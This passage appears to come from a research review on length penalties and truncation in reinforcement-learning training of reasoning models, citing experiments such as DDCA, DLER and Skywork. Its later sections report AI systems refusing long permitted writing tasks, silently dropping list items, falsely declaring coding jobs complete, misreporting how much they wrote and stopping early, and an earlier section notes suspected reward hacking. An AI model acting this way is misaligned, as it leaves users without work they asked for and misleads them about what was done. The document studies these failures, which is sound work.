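Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trace the accuracy lost under simple length penalties to two structural faults. They analyse the linear charge on correct answers, before any division by the standard deviation. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct and the correct ones have mean length $\bar{L}_C$, a correct answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(L_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar{L}_C\right)$$

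The first fault, which they call dilution of the length baseline, is in the second bracket. The formula compares a correct answer's length with only a fraction of the average correct length. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and both have 8,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, each has an advantage of 0.45, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. Both lose 0.30 even though they are the same length, because the six wrong answers lower the baseline to 2,000 tokens.

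This fault depends on the training program. In the example, dividing by the standard deviation gives both correct answers an advantage of 1.73, with or without the penalty. The developers who need to watch for dilution are therefore those who drop the division to keep a small penalty small.

The second fault, difficulty-penalty mismatch, follows from the break-even rule. A single fixed penalty can outweigh the reward for the long reasoning that hard problems need and still be too small to remove padding from answers to easy ones.

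Peng and colleagues' fix, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), computes separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares a correct answer's length only with those of the other correct answers, then multiplies the result by the share of the group that is correct. If two of eight answers are correct, the length advantage is scaled to a quarter of its full size. DDCA divides neither advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

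They trained two reasoning models of 1.5 billion parameters on 2,470 competition problems and tested them on four sets of maths problems. The table compares DDCA against training without a length penalty and against standard GRPO with a linear length penalty.

| Model and training | GSM8K (school level) | AIME 2025 (competition) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, no penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens | 68.1%, 6,061 tokens |
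| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, linear charge | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens | 64.6%, 4,747 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens | 68.5%, 4,908 tokens |
| DeepScaleR, no penalty | 87.2%, 1,424 tokens | 30.8%, 7,994 tokens | 72.5%, 4,182 tokens |
| DeepScaleR, linear charge | 77.2%, 224 tokens | 27.5%, 6,437 tokens | 68.3%, 2,981 tokens |
| DeepScaleR, DDCA | 86.9%, 672 tokens | 29.8%, 6,109 tokens | 72.2%, 3,095 tokens |

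DDCA kept average accuracy within half a point of training without a penalty and cut tokens by 19% and 26% for the two models. The linear penalty lowered accuracy by about four points for both models. Most of that loss came from the easy school problems, where accuracy fell by 9 and 10 points and length by about 80%. A mismatch of the kind Peng and colleagues describe would have left answers to the easy problems too long. The results fit better with $\gamma$ cancelling in unanimous groups, since most groups on easy problems are nearly unanimous. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the runs with the linear penalty used GRPO and the other runs used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

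Peng and colleagues also removed each half of the repair in turn. Without the scaling by the share of correct answers, accuracy on the AIME fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, a little over one of the exam's 30 problems, averaged over 16 attempts. Without the separate comparison among correct answers, accuracy hardly changed on MATH500, a set of medium difficulty, but the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973. If dilution made the penalty on correct answers too heavy, bringing it back should have made answers shorter. These tests therefore support the scaling more than the account of the first fault. The results all concern maths problems whose answers a program can check, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether they carry over to open-ended writing.

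### What older theory says about extra rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning studied extra rewards long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, potential-based shaping, gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the difference for each move from one state to the next:

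$$F(s, s') = d\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $d$ is the discount factor. With $d = 1$, the extra rewards in an episode add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, whatever happens in between.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the point with a simulated bicycle that has to reach a goal. If each move towards the goal earns a bonus and moves away carry no extra penalty, riding in circles earns more reward than arriving. This happened in a 1998 experiment, in which the simulated rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With potential-based bonuses, moving away from the goal cancels the bonus earned by moving towards it, so a full circle earns no bonus.

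*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that in tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. In its example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, shaping raises the total reward to 1,000 for the first ending but only 110 for the second.

A per-token penalty fails this condition. Writing it as a potential would mean setting $\Phi$ to $-\gamma$ times the number of tokens so far, so the potential at the end would be $-\gamma L$, which depends on the length of the answer. The developer could bring it to zero by adding the whole penalty back after the last token, but then no penalty would remain. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any extra reward of another form may give the highest total reward to a policy that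 is worse at the task. For a length penalty, the missing knowledge is how the chance of success grows with length, which the break-even rule uses.

This theory carries over to language models quite directly, because writing an answer is an episode that ends and the same calculations apply. *Length Value Model* (2026) also distinguishes a direct length penalty, which changes what the model is trained to optimise, from shaping based on predicted length, which only spreads the feedback over the tokens. But a developer can't use the theorem to judge whether a penalty is too high, because it concerns the best possible policy, not the one that limited training reaches. *TACO* (2026), which uses shaping to train models that call tools, treats the theorem under GRPO's normalisation as an argument for soundness, not a guarantee. A developer who penalises length also usually wants to change the best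 policy. *SHAPE* deliberately departs from the theorem because the original objective doesn't account for how much computation is used.

### Time limits the model cannot see

Hard cutoffs are also used in robot control and simple games, where training often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) studied agents that can't tell whether they have one step left or a hundred. In one of their examples, jumping earns 1 but leads to a trap that subtracts 1 for every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that can't see the time does best never to jump.

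In another example, an agent on a small grid has three steps to reach one of two goals, and each move carries a penalty of 1. The agent that couldn't see the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away. The agent that could see the time learned to stay put when no goal was within reach. This second result is the closer parallel to early stopping. With a penalty on each move and too few steps to reach a goal, staying put was the right policy, and the agent learned it because it could see the time.

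The comparison holds best when a developer trains a model under several output caps without stating them. The model can then learn only a compromise between careful work and quick guesses. The comparison is weaker with a single fixed cap. Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit never varies, an agent only needs to know how much time has passed. A language model can estimate this from the text it has written so far. The failure on the grid also depended on a learning method that updates estimates from other estimates. GRPO uses the reward of the complete answer, so it doesn't have that fault.

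When a limit exists only to make training convenient, Pardo and colleagues advise adding an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cutoff, rather than treating the cutoff as the end of the task. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes went on to hop for at least a million steps. A developer who caps training answers at 8,000 tokens to save computing, but will allow 60,000 in use, is also setting a limit for convenience. GRPO has no such estimate to add, because it doesn't learn values for unfinished text. Masking is the nearest substitute, but it only drops the truncated answer and doesn't estimate the reward the finished answer might have earned.

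### When ending the episode is the best move

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert. In one common method, a second model scores how expert-like each step is. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) showed in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that if these scores are always negative, the agent tends to end the episode quickly to avoid collecting more of them, which they call termination bias. In one game, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. An agent that received the same negative score at every step went to the nearest door. They put its success rate at 25%, as expected by chance, though their results table gives 38%.

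Scores that are always positive produced the mirror image. Those agents wandered around collecting reward and almost never finished.

A penalty on every token is likewise a negative reward at every step, and a language model can end its answer at any step. But the door result comes from an agent with no information about the task. When a trained judge gave the negative scores, the agent found the red door 93% of the time, and allowing positive scores as well raised this only to 97%. An assistant also normally receives a reward for success at the end, which can outweigh the penalties. And because it starts with pretrained writing habits, it may seldom try stopping in the middle of a list, and training can't reinforce stopping there if the model never does it.

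Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove the extreme case in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. If all rewards are negative and some action is certain to end the interaction immediately, the agent takes such an action. It avoids such actions if rewards are never negative and some alternative has positive value. This follows because ending is worth zero, which is more than any sum of negative rewards and less than any positive value. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes ending from the worst outcome to the best.

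For an assistant, the theorem describes a task that the model can't solve at all, with a length penalty on every answer. Every attempt then earns a negative reward, and the shortest possible refusal loses least. If the model has some chance of success, the break-even rule applies instead. The developer also chooses the value of ending, since a grader can give a refusal −1 instead of 0. When each answer gets a single reward, adding a constant to every answer's reward has no effect, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. Adding a constant to every token's reward does matter, because longer answers have more tokens.

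### Whether stopping spreads to other tasks

All these calculations treat each task separately, but the same weights produce the answers to all of them. In the shopkeeper's catalogue example, the reward is the share of descriptions translated correctly. With a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, each further description adds about 0.025 to the reward and 0.0075 to the penalty. Continuing therefore raises the net reward at every step up to the fortieth, so the penalty does not favor stopping after twelve.

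But the same model may also have trained on hard maths problems under the same length penalty, where guessing earned more reward. It could have learned a narrow habit, such as guessing when a proof looks hopeless, or a broader one of wrapping up whenever the work ahead looks long. The broader habit would cut the catalogue short even though finishing it earns more. Both habits earn the same reward on the maths problems, so nobody can work out from the penalty which one the model learned. The experiments above don't settle it either, since Peng and colleagues trained and tested on maths, and Jena and colleagues tested their agents on the same games they had used for training.

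## What training experiments show about length and accuracy

Most experiments on length penalties train a model on maths problems, check only the final result, and compare accuracy and answer length. This is a narrower test than whether an assistant finishes a job. The user needs only the result, so a model that drops some of its reasoning leaves out nothing the user asked for, unlike one that cuts short the shopkeeper's catalogue. The harm appears only as wrong results. The models in this section are also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. But the experiments can still show whether a limit in training leaves a lasting habit, and on which problems that habit leads to wrong results.

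### A fixed limit and hard problems

Liu and colleagues tried the simplest penalty, a hard cutoff, before testing their own reward. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that can normally write up to 32,768 tokens, with limits of 8,192, 6,144 and 4,096 tokens. The table gives accuracy and average length on four sets of maths problems. AMC is an American school competition that is easier than the AIME, and OlympiadBench collects olympiad-style problems.

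| Training limit | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9%, 5,042 tokens | 71.6%, 8,202 tokens | 43.3%, 11,510 tokens | 28.9%, 15,956 tokens |
| 8,192 tokens | 81.8%, 1,795 tokens | 70.9%, 2,560 tokens | 43.9%, 2,841 tokens | 24.8%, 4,465 tokens |
| 6,144 tokens | 80.9%, 1,351 tokens | 66.2%, 1,917 tokens | 42.1%, 1,947 tokens | 20.2%, 2,821 tokens |
| 4,096 tokens | 77.7%, 1,054 tokens | 62.2%, 1,484 tokens | 38.5%, 1,564 tokens | 19.2%, 2,481 tokens |

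With the 8,192-token limit, the average answer became 71% shorter and average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. AIME accuracy fell by 4.1 points, slightly more than one of the test's 30 problems. The losses grew as the limit tightened. At 4,096 tokens, the model had lost about a third of its original AIME score, compared with 13% of its AMC score and 7% of its MATH500 score. The AMC score fell by almost as many percentage points as the AIME score (9.4 and 9.7), so the AIME loss was proportionally larger mainly because the original score was so low.

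Truncation explains much of this pattern. The 8,192-token limit cut off over 45% of all answers at the start of training and still cut off more than 10% after 200 steps. Most of the original model's AIME answers had exceeded that limit, but few of its MATH500 answers had, so many attempts at hard problems received no reward even when the reasoning was sound. When one attempt was correct and finished within the limit, training reinforced whatever had made it short. Most of the useful training signal came from problems that needed only short reasoning, and the resulting weight updates also affected how the model answered AIME problems.

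A model's answers can average more tokens than the problems require. The original model averaged 11,510 tokens on OlympiadBench, yet its accuracy there rose slightly after training with a limit of 8,192. Many of those tokens probably came from failed attempts, which can be cut short without lowering accuracy. When *DLER* split a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME answers into steps, correct answers averaged 245 steps and wrong answers 736.

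The table has no control run without a limit, so the true cost of the limits could be higher than it suggests.

### Punishing or masking answers that overrun

Marking a truncated answer wrong can punish sound reasoning, and masking is meant to prevent this. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested masking on 7-billion-parameter models with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In the main run, which didn't use masking, the limit cut off about 40% of answers at the start of training. Overall training accuracy rose throughout, but the accuracy of the answers that finished fell sharply in the first 100 steps and then recovered slightly.

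He and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected reward on a prompt into two factors:

$$\text{reward} = p \times a$$

where $p$ is the chance that an answer finishes within the limit and $a$ is the accuracy of the answers that do. The model can raise its reward by finishing more often, by being right more often, or both. At first nearly all the gain came from finishing more often.

The early fall in $a$ doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning got worse. Suppose 60 of 100 answers finish and 42 of those are right, an accuracy of 70%. Training then shortens 30 of the other 40 enough to finish. These were attempts at harder problems, so only 12 are right. The accuracy of finished answers falls to 60% (54 of 90) entirely because they now include these harder problems, while the original 60 answers haven't changed.

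The team compared three ways of treating truncated answers. The first punishes them. The second calculates the group's mean and standard deviation with the truncated answers counted as zeros, then masks those answers. The third removes the truncated answers before calculating anything. If two of four answers finish and are correct, and the limit cuts off the other two, the advantages are:

| Treatment | Correct answers that finished | Truncated answers |
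|---|---|---|
| Punish | +1 | −1 |
| Mask after computing the averages | +1 | 0 |
| Mask before computing the averages | 0 | 0 |

Masking truncated answers after the comparison preserves the incentive to finish, since finished answers still gain from being compared with them. Masking them before the comparison removes that incentive. It also lets the model avoid losing reward for a wrong answer by running past the length limit.

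Masking truncated answers beforehand raised the accuracy of finished answers, as intended, but the share of truncated answers also rose and overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the reward. The rise in accuracy may also have been another effect of counting, if only the easier problems still produced finished answers. Masking afterwards gave results between those of masking beforehand and punishing truncated answers. When the team tested all three models on the AIME with room for 32,000 tokens, they scored the same, and the model trained with punishment used fewer tokens. The final Skywork recipe therefore punishes truncated answers.

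Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, a report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from NVIDIA, reached a different conclusion about short limits. They raised the limit in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000, and compared masking with punishment at each one. Masking clearly helped at 8,000, where the limit cut off about 30% of answers at the start. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 the model did better when truncated answers were punished:

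| Treatment at 32,000 tokens | Room in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 32,000 tokens | 70.2% | 62.3% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Punish | 32,000 tokens | 71.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| Mask | 64,000 tokens | 72.4% | 64.5% | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Punish | 64,000 tokens | 73.0% | 64.8% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

The AIME differences are small. An AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points even after averaging 64 attempts, according to the report, so a gap of 1.2 points could be chance. The gap on the newer version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is larger, at about three points. This stage of training used only maths problems, so if the gap is real, the treatment of overlong maths answers improved the model's coding.

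The two teams may disagree about the 8,000-token limit because they started from different models and chose different training problems. But one explanation fits both sets of results. When a limit cuts off a third of all answers, many of the truncated answers are probably sound, and penalizing them gives the model a false training signal. If few answers reach the limit, a larger share of the truncated ones have probably gone wrong already, and penalizing them does little harm.

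### Short limits first, longer ones later

The effects of training with a short length limit need not be permanent. After the 8,000-token training stage, the Skywork maths model's average AIME answer fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy, even though the test allowed 32,000 tokens. When He and colleagues raised the training limit, the model's answers grew longer again and its accuracy improved.

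One experiment compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. The first trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout, while the second started at 8,000 and switched to 16,000 at step 540. The second caught up within roughly 500 steps of the switch, and both reached about 60% on the AIME. Over 1,000 steps, starting with the shorter limit saved about 100 hours of training time.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found that a first stage with a limit of 8,000 tokens could help later training. That stage lowered their model's score on the 2025 AIME from 48.4% to 44.6% and cut its average answer from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. But after a second stage at 16,000 tokens, the model reached 56.7%, while a copy that skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8%. The researchers suggest that the short limit taught the model a more compact way of reasoning, which it could then extend. Lengthening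 the first stage from 1,200 steps to 2,300 brought no further benefit, with a score of 54.8% after the second stage.

These results suggest that the habit can be reversed, at least when the developer continues training with a higher length limit and rewards correct longer answers. If the developer stops after the stage with the lower limit, the answers stay shorter.

### Whether the optimiser is to blame

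*DLER*, another NVIDIA paper, makes the strongest case for hard cutoffs. It argues that earlier attempts lost accuracy because of three faults in the optimiser (the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the model), not because of the penalty.

The first is noise in the advantages. Under a tight limit, whether an answer earns a reward depends partly on whether it happens to finish in time. Over a batch of 512 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average variance within a group was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with 4,000. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can exaggerate a lucky result. If one of 16 answers finishes and is right, its advantage is about 3.9. *DLER* still subtracts the group's mean, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that deviation is 0.4, the same answer's advantage is about 2.3. In a test on the AIME with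 a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy kept falling under GRPO. With *DLER*'s calculation, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher, with answers of about the same length.

The second fault is a loss of variety in the model's outputs, called entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. GRPO limits how much any one token's probability can change in an update, and ignores tokens that would exceed the limit. It ignores only about 1% of tokens, but these include many words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which often begin a new step or a change of approach. Ignoring them discourages the model from exploring other lines of reasoning. *DLER* allows larger increases in probability, so these words still count in the update.

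The third is a shortage of useful problems. At the start of training with a 4,000-token limit, almost half of the prompts produced 16 answers that all earned no reward. Later, nearly 40% produced 16 correct answers. These prompts were mostly easy and pulled the model towards ever shorter output. In one run, the average answer levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. *DLER* discards both kinds of prompt and draws new ones until the batch is full. With this change, answers first became shorter, then gradually grew to use more of the limit.

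The full recipe gave these results on three models, each tested with room for 32,000 tokens. The lengths are averages over five sets of maths problems:

| Starting model | Training limit | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 4,000 tokens | 84.3% to 87.0% | 29.8% to 34.4% | 10,499 to 2,466 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 4,000 tokens | 93.6% to 94.2% | 55.4% to 55.6% | 7,747 to 2,405 tokens |
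| Llama-Nemotron, 8 billion parameters | 6,000 tokens | 95.4% to 95.0% | 66.4% to 63.5% | 5,996 to 2,735 tokens |

The first row supports the argument well. Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model with almost the same limit, and its AIME score fell by 9.7 points, whereas under *DLER* it rose by 4.6. Hou and colleagues, who also lowered their limit in stages from 4,000 tokens, reported a small gain in accuracy for a model of that size. So the limit alone doesn't determine the loss of accuracy.

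*DLER* also combined its optimiser with three other penalties, including L1-Max and the bonus for answers within a target length. None of them beat the plain cutoff on both accuracy and brevity; they only traded one for the other. If that result holds generally, a developer should fix the optimiser before designing a more elaborate penalty.

The claim that the penalty itself does not reduce accuracy is harder to defend. In the third row, the AIME score fell by 2.9 points. *DLER* attributes the fall to the training problems, which it describes as too easy for such a strong model. That may be right, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that a stronger model gains less from extra training, so those gains don't hide the accuracy lost to the limit. The fall could also be chance, since the score is based on 16 attempts at each of 30 problems. The NVIDIA report on *AceReason-Nemotron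 1.1* puts the standard deviation of such a score at 1.8 points.

*DLER* recovered the lost accuracy by blending the two models. It kept the largest 25% of the weight changes, scaled them down to 70% of their size, and added them to the original model. The blend scored 66.7% on the AIME with answers 46% shorter than the original's. The same uncertainty applies to this rise in accuracy as to the earlier fall.

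Even the successful experiments compare the trained model with the original, not with a copy trained by the improved optimiser under a generous limit, which might have done much better. The Skywork maths model started from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and, after stages with longer limits, scored 69.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 55.6% for *DLER*'s version. The two teams used different problems and training schedules, so the limit may not explain the whole 14-point difference. But the difference shows that keeping the original score is a modest standard, because a model can meet it and still miss most of what reward training could have added.

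A better optimiser can't stop every length penalty from reducing accuracy. Arora and Zanette had already dropped the division by the group's standard deviation, but accuracy on school-level problems still fell by about 11 points at their strongest setting. The four penalties that *DLER* compared all had a target of 4,000 tokens, which is ample for most such problems.

*DLER* also supports short answers because they leave time for more attempts. Its 7-billion-parameter model produced 256 attempts at each AIME problem in 85 seconds, and at least one was right for 83% of the problems. The original model took 221 seconds to reach that figure with 16 attempts. The extra attempts help when software can check which one is right, as it can for code with good tests, but a user with a maths problem would still have to choose among the answers.

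### When the training limit changes the method

The results so far leave open whether a limit only removes spare tokens or also changes how the model solves problems. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* by varying only the training limit, from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a root of a polynomial equation, with a reward for correct results. They then tested each model on new problems of the same kind and on unfamiliar ones, expressions with mixed arithmetic operations.

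The researchers tested the models in two ways. In one, each model had the same token limit as in training, so a model trained at 256 tokens might have done badly only because it ran out of tokens. In the other, every model had 4,096 tokens, so any differences caused by the test's limit should have disappeared.

On the familiar polynomial problems, accuracy peaked with a training limit of 256 tokens and fell slightly at longer limits. On the unfamiliar arithmetic, it kept improving up to the longest limit. Both patterns remained when all the models had 4,096 tokens in the test. The main score counted a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts was right, and scoring single attempts gave similar results. A developer who checked only the familiar problems would have chosen the 256-token limit and missed that longer limits improved accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

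The course of training suggests a reason. With limits of 128 and 256 tokens, the average reward stayed near zero for a long time, then began to rise almost exactly when the average answer suddenly became shorter. These models ended up giving results with little reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, answers grew longer throughout training.

Models trained at different token lengths answered a question that depended on the smallest root of $5x^3 + 13x^2 + 4x - 4 = 0$, which is −2. The model trained at 128 tokens gave the right result with no working. The one trained at 256 tokens listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, two of which are wrong, and then called −2 the smallest despite having listed −4. Its final result was still right and would have earned the full reward. The model trained at 4,096 tokens tried possible roots one by one, found −2 and solved the remaining quadratic equation. It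 wrongly rejected −1 as a root along the way, but found it again when it solved the quadratic. One equation proves little, but it shows how a reward for the final result can reinforce working that would be useless on another problem.

Xue and colleagues also offer a theoretical account that treats a model's prediction as the sum of a general method and a shortcut that works only on familiar problems. A good shortcut can keep errors low on familiar problems, but errors on unfamiliar ones can't fall until the general method improves, which takes more reasoning steps in their examples. In one simplified case, allowing eight steps instead of one cuts the error on unfamiliar problems from at least 0.81 to at most 0.056, while the error on familiar ones stays below 0.006. The result depends on training discouraging the shortcut more than the general method, and they don't claim that this always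 happens.

This study gives the clearest evidence in this section that a training limit can shape a model's behaviour when the model has plenty of room to answer, but the study is small. It used one model, one pair of topics and 100 test problems per topic, and averaged three training runs. The tight limits were also extreme, since 128 tokens is barely enough for a paragraph of working. That may be why the result differs from that of Hou and colleagues, who found that a larger model trained under a 2,000-token limit still wrote long answers to AIME problems. Their model could often reason to a result within the limit, whereas the smaller one received almost no reward until it dropped most of its reasoning.

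The poor results on unfamiliar problems also don't establish learned avoidance, because the same accuracy scores could occur whether the model can still work step by step but has stopped doing so, or training has weakened that ability.

### Shorter answers without a length penalty

If a model's answers become shorter during training, a length penalty isn't necessarily the cause. In Arora and Zanette's experiment, answers became shorter even in the control run, where the penalty was zero. Rewarding correct results can shorten answers if successful attempts tend to be shorter than failed ones, as they were in the AIME answers that *DLER* examined.

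The way a training program averages its updates can also favour short answers. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If two correct answers have the same advantage, but one has 2,000 tokens and the other 8,000, each token of the shorter one is reinforced four times as strongly. Among wrong answers, the division favours long ones, because each of their tokens is discouraged less. The net effect therefore depends on how often the model is right. Training on mostly easy problems would tend to shorten answers, even though the reward does not depend on length. He et al. dropped this division to reduce what they call implicit length bias. Someone looking for the cause of short answers would have to check this step in the training code as well as the reward.

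Developers can also shorten answers after training. *Length Value Model* describes a second model that estimates, at every token, how much text is still to come. The system uses these estimates to favour tokens that lead to shorter answers, without changing the assistant's weights. On school-level maths problems, with answers of around 200 tokens, this kept accuracy at about 63%, compared with 6% under a hard token budget. Users of such a system would see short answers even if the assistant had never been trained with a length penalty, and the answers would get longer again if the second model were switched off.

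## Recognising early stopping in deployed assistants

Unlike researchers running a training experiment, someone using a commercial assistant usually doesn't know which reward the model received and can judge only from its output. Asked for 40 translations, an assistant might refuse because the job is too long, supply a sample or an outline, leave items out without comment, report the job as complete when it isn't, or pause to ask whether it should continue. Researchers have documented all of these behaviours in named models, mostly from 2025 or earlier.

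### Refusals and outlines

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on writing texts of set lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese). The tasks ranged from answering questions and summarising to writing stories and reports. At the longest settings, many models fell short, and some openly refused to write so much. The researchers call both responses lazy strategies.

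In a direct refusal, the model writes almost nothing of what the user wanted. In one case, OpenAI's o3-mini replied only, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." In a refusal with attempt, the model calls the full text too long and then supplies part of it or a substitute. DeepSeek-R1 cited platform limits and gave a framework with a few sample chapters. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the opening of a story and offered to continue in later messages.

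Direct refusals and shortened answers were both very rare when the prompt asked for an exact length of 1,024 words or fewer. At 4,096 words, they made up less than 5% of most models' answers. At 8,192 words, the average across all models passed 10%, and the rates for o1-mini and o3-mini came close to 50%. In these cases, o3-mini mostly refused directly, while o1-mini usually wrote something shorter. The Llama models had the lowest rates.

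Zhang and colleagues found these answers by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "a single response". They counted a flagged answer of under 100 words as a direct refusal and a longer one as a refusal with attempt. This method misses answers that stop early without comment. It could also flag a story in which a character apologises, although the very low rates at shorter lengths suggest this seldom happened. Some of the refusals were reasonable. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a shorter summary of a Chinese government briefing instead of stretching it to 8,192 characters, on the grounds that a summary should be concise.

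The results for o3-mini show most clearly that a refusal need not reflect a lack of ability. When the prompt asked for exactly 8,192 words, its English answers fell 80% short on average and its Chinese ones 47% short. When the prompt asked for at least 8,192 words, the average shortfall across both languages was only 12%, the smallest of any model. The model could therefore write nearly the full length on the same kinds of task, but whether it did depended on a small change of wording. This doesn't prove learned avoidance, because an exact target is harder to meet, and a model that can't count its own words may refuse one even if it would attempt a minimum.

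Even with a minimum, o3-mini's output collapsed at greater lengths. It fell 72% short of 16,384 words and 97% short of 32,768.

### Missing items

An incomplete list can be harder to notice than an outright refusal because the user may not realise that anything is missing. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for eight to ten challenges in aligning AI with human values. It listed five, ended with a general statement and gave no sign that it had stopped early. When asked a question about quantum mechanics that listed five topics, it left out two.

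Ma and Liu also asked for a 1,000-word essay. GPT-4o wrote 326 words and a DeepSeek model wrote 130. When they added an instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible, the two models wrote 988 and 712 words. GPT-4o could evidently write an essay of about the requested length, but did so only with the extra instruction. With the same instruction, its answer to the list of challenges shrank from 299 words to 269.

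The study used only three prompts, and the published table has five rows, apparently with one answer per condition. Ma and Liu also raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, when they added the instruction, so either change could have lengthened the essays. The study documents that the fault occurs, but three prompts are far too few to support its conclusion that laziness is pervasive.

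### False claims of completion, and requests to proceed

Some models misreport how much they have written. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to end its text with a count of the words it had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, repeated the number in the instruction even when its text was a different length. Other models overestimated the length of their long texts, which were too short. A model that overestimates how much it has written may stop early for that reason, even if it has no tendency to avoid long work.

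An agent can end a whole job early by falsely claiming it is complete. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tests whether coding agents can build a complete Python library from a written specification, starting with an empty folder. It has 104 tasks, with specifications averaging 18,800 tokens. Each result is checked with the original library's tests. The agents work without human help and with no limit on the number of turns.

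The benchmark distinguishes early termination, in which the agent declares the job finished in fewer than 100 turns, from non-finish, in which it never declares the job finished. Non-finish covers agents that halt to wait for the user as well as those that run out of time. Three models show how different the patterns can be:

| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Average turns | Tests passed |
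|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

According to *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 tended to set up part of the project and then ask whether it should proceed, and the work ended there because nobody answered. None of its runs went beyond 165 turns, while other models continued for several hundred, so most of its unfinished runs probably stopped this way. In a chat, the user can answer such a question with one short reply, and OpenAI's own guidance favours offering to continue when an answer can't fit. The same habit is much more damaging when a developer leaves an agent to work overnight.

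Qwen3-Thinking declared success more often. *NL2Repo-Bench* suggests that the model concluded from its reasoning that the code was correct, and so skipped the tests that would have shown otherwise. This is a guess based on the model's behaviour, though it fits with Qwen3-Thinking never using the agent's task-tracking tool.

The 100-turn figure is a rough measure because it counts effort rather than missing work, and an agent might finish a small library properly in 60 turns. But in a separate experiment, scores rose steadily as the turn limit increased from 50 to 200, so stopping before 100 probably does leave useful work undone. Early stopping explains only part of the low scores. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always kept going to the end, and its libraries still failed most of the tests. Many failures came from code that was present but badly connected, which is closer to an execution error than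 to early stopping.

### Context anxiety

Context anxiety is the informal name for a model wrapping up early because it estimates, often wrongly, that it is running short of tokens. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) gives an early account of it. Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent that runs on other companies' models, and rebuilt it when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that was aware of its own context window.

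As its context window filled, Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its progress and hurry towards a fix. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even with plenty of room left. Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. An instruction at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to stop this, so the developers repeated it at the end.

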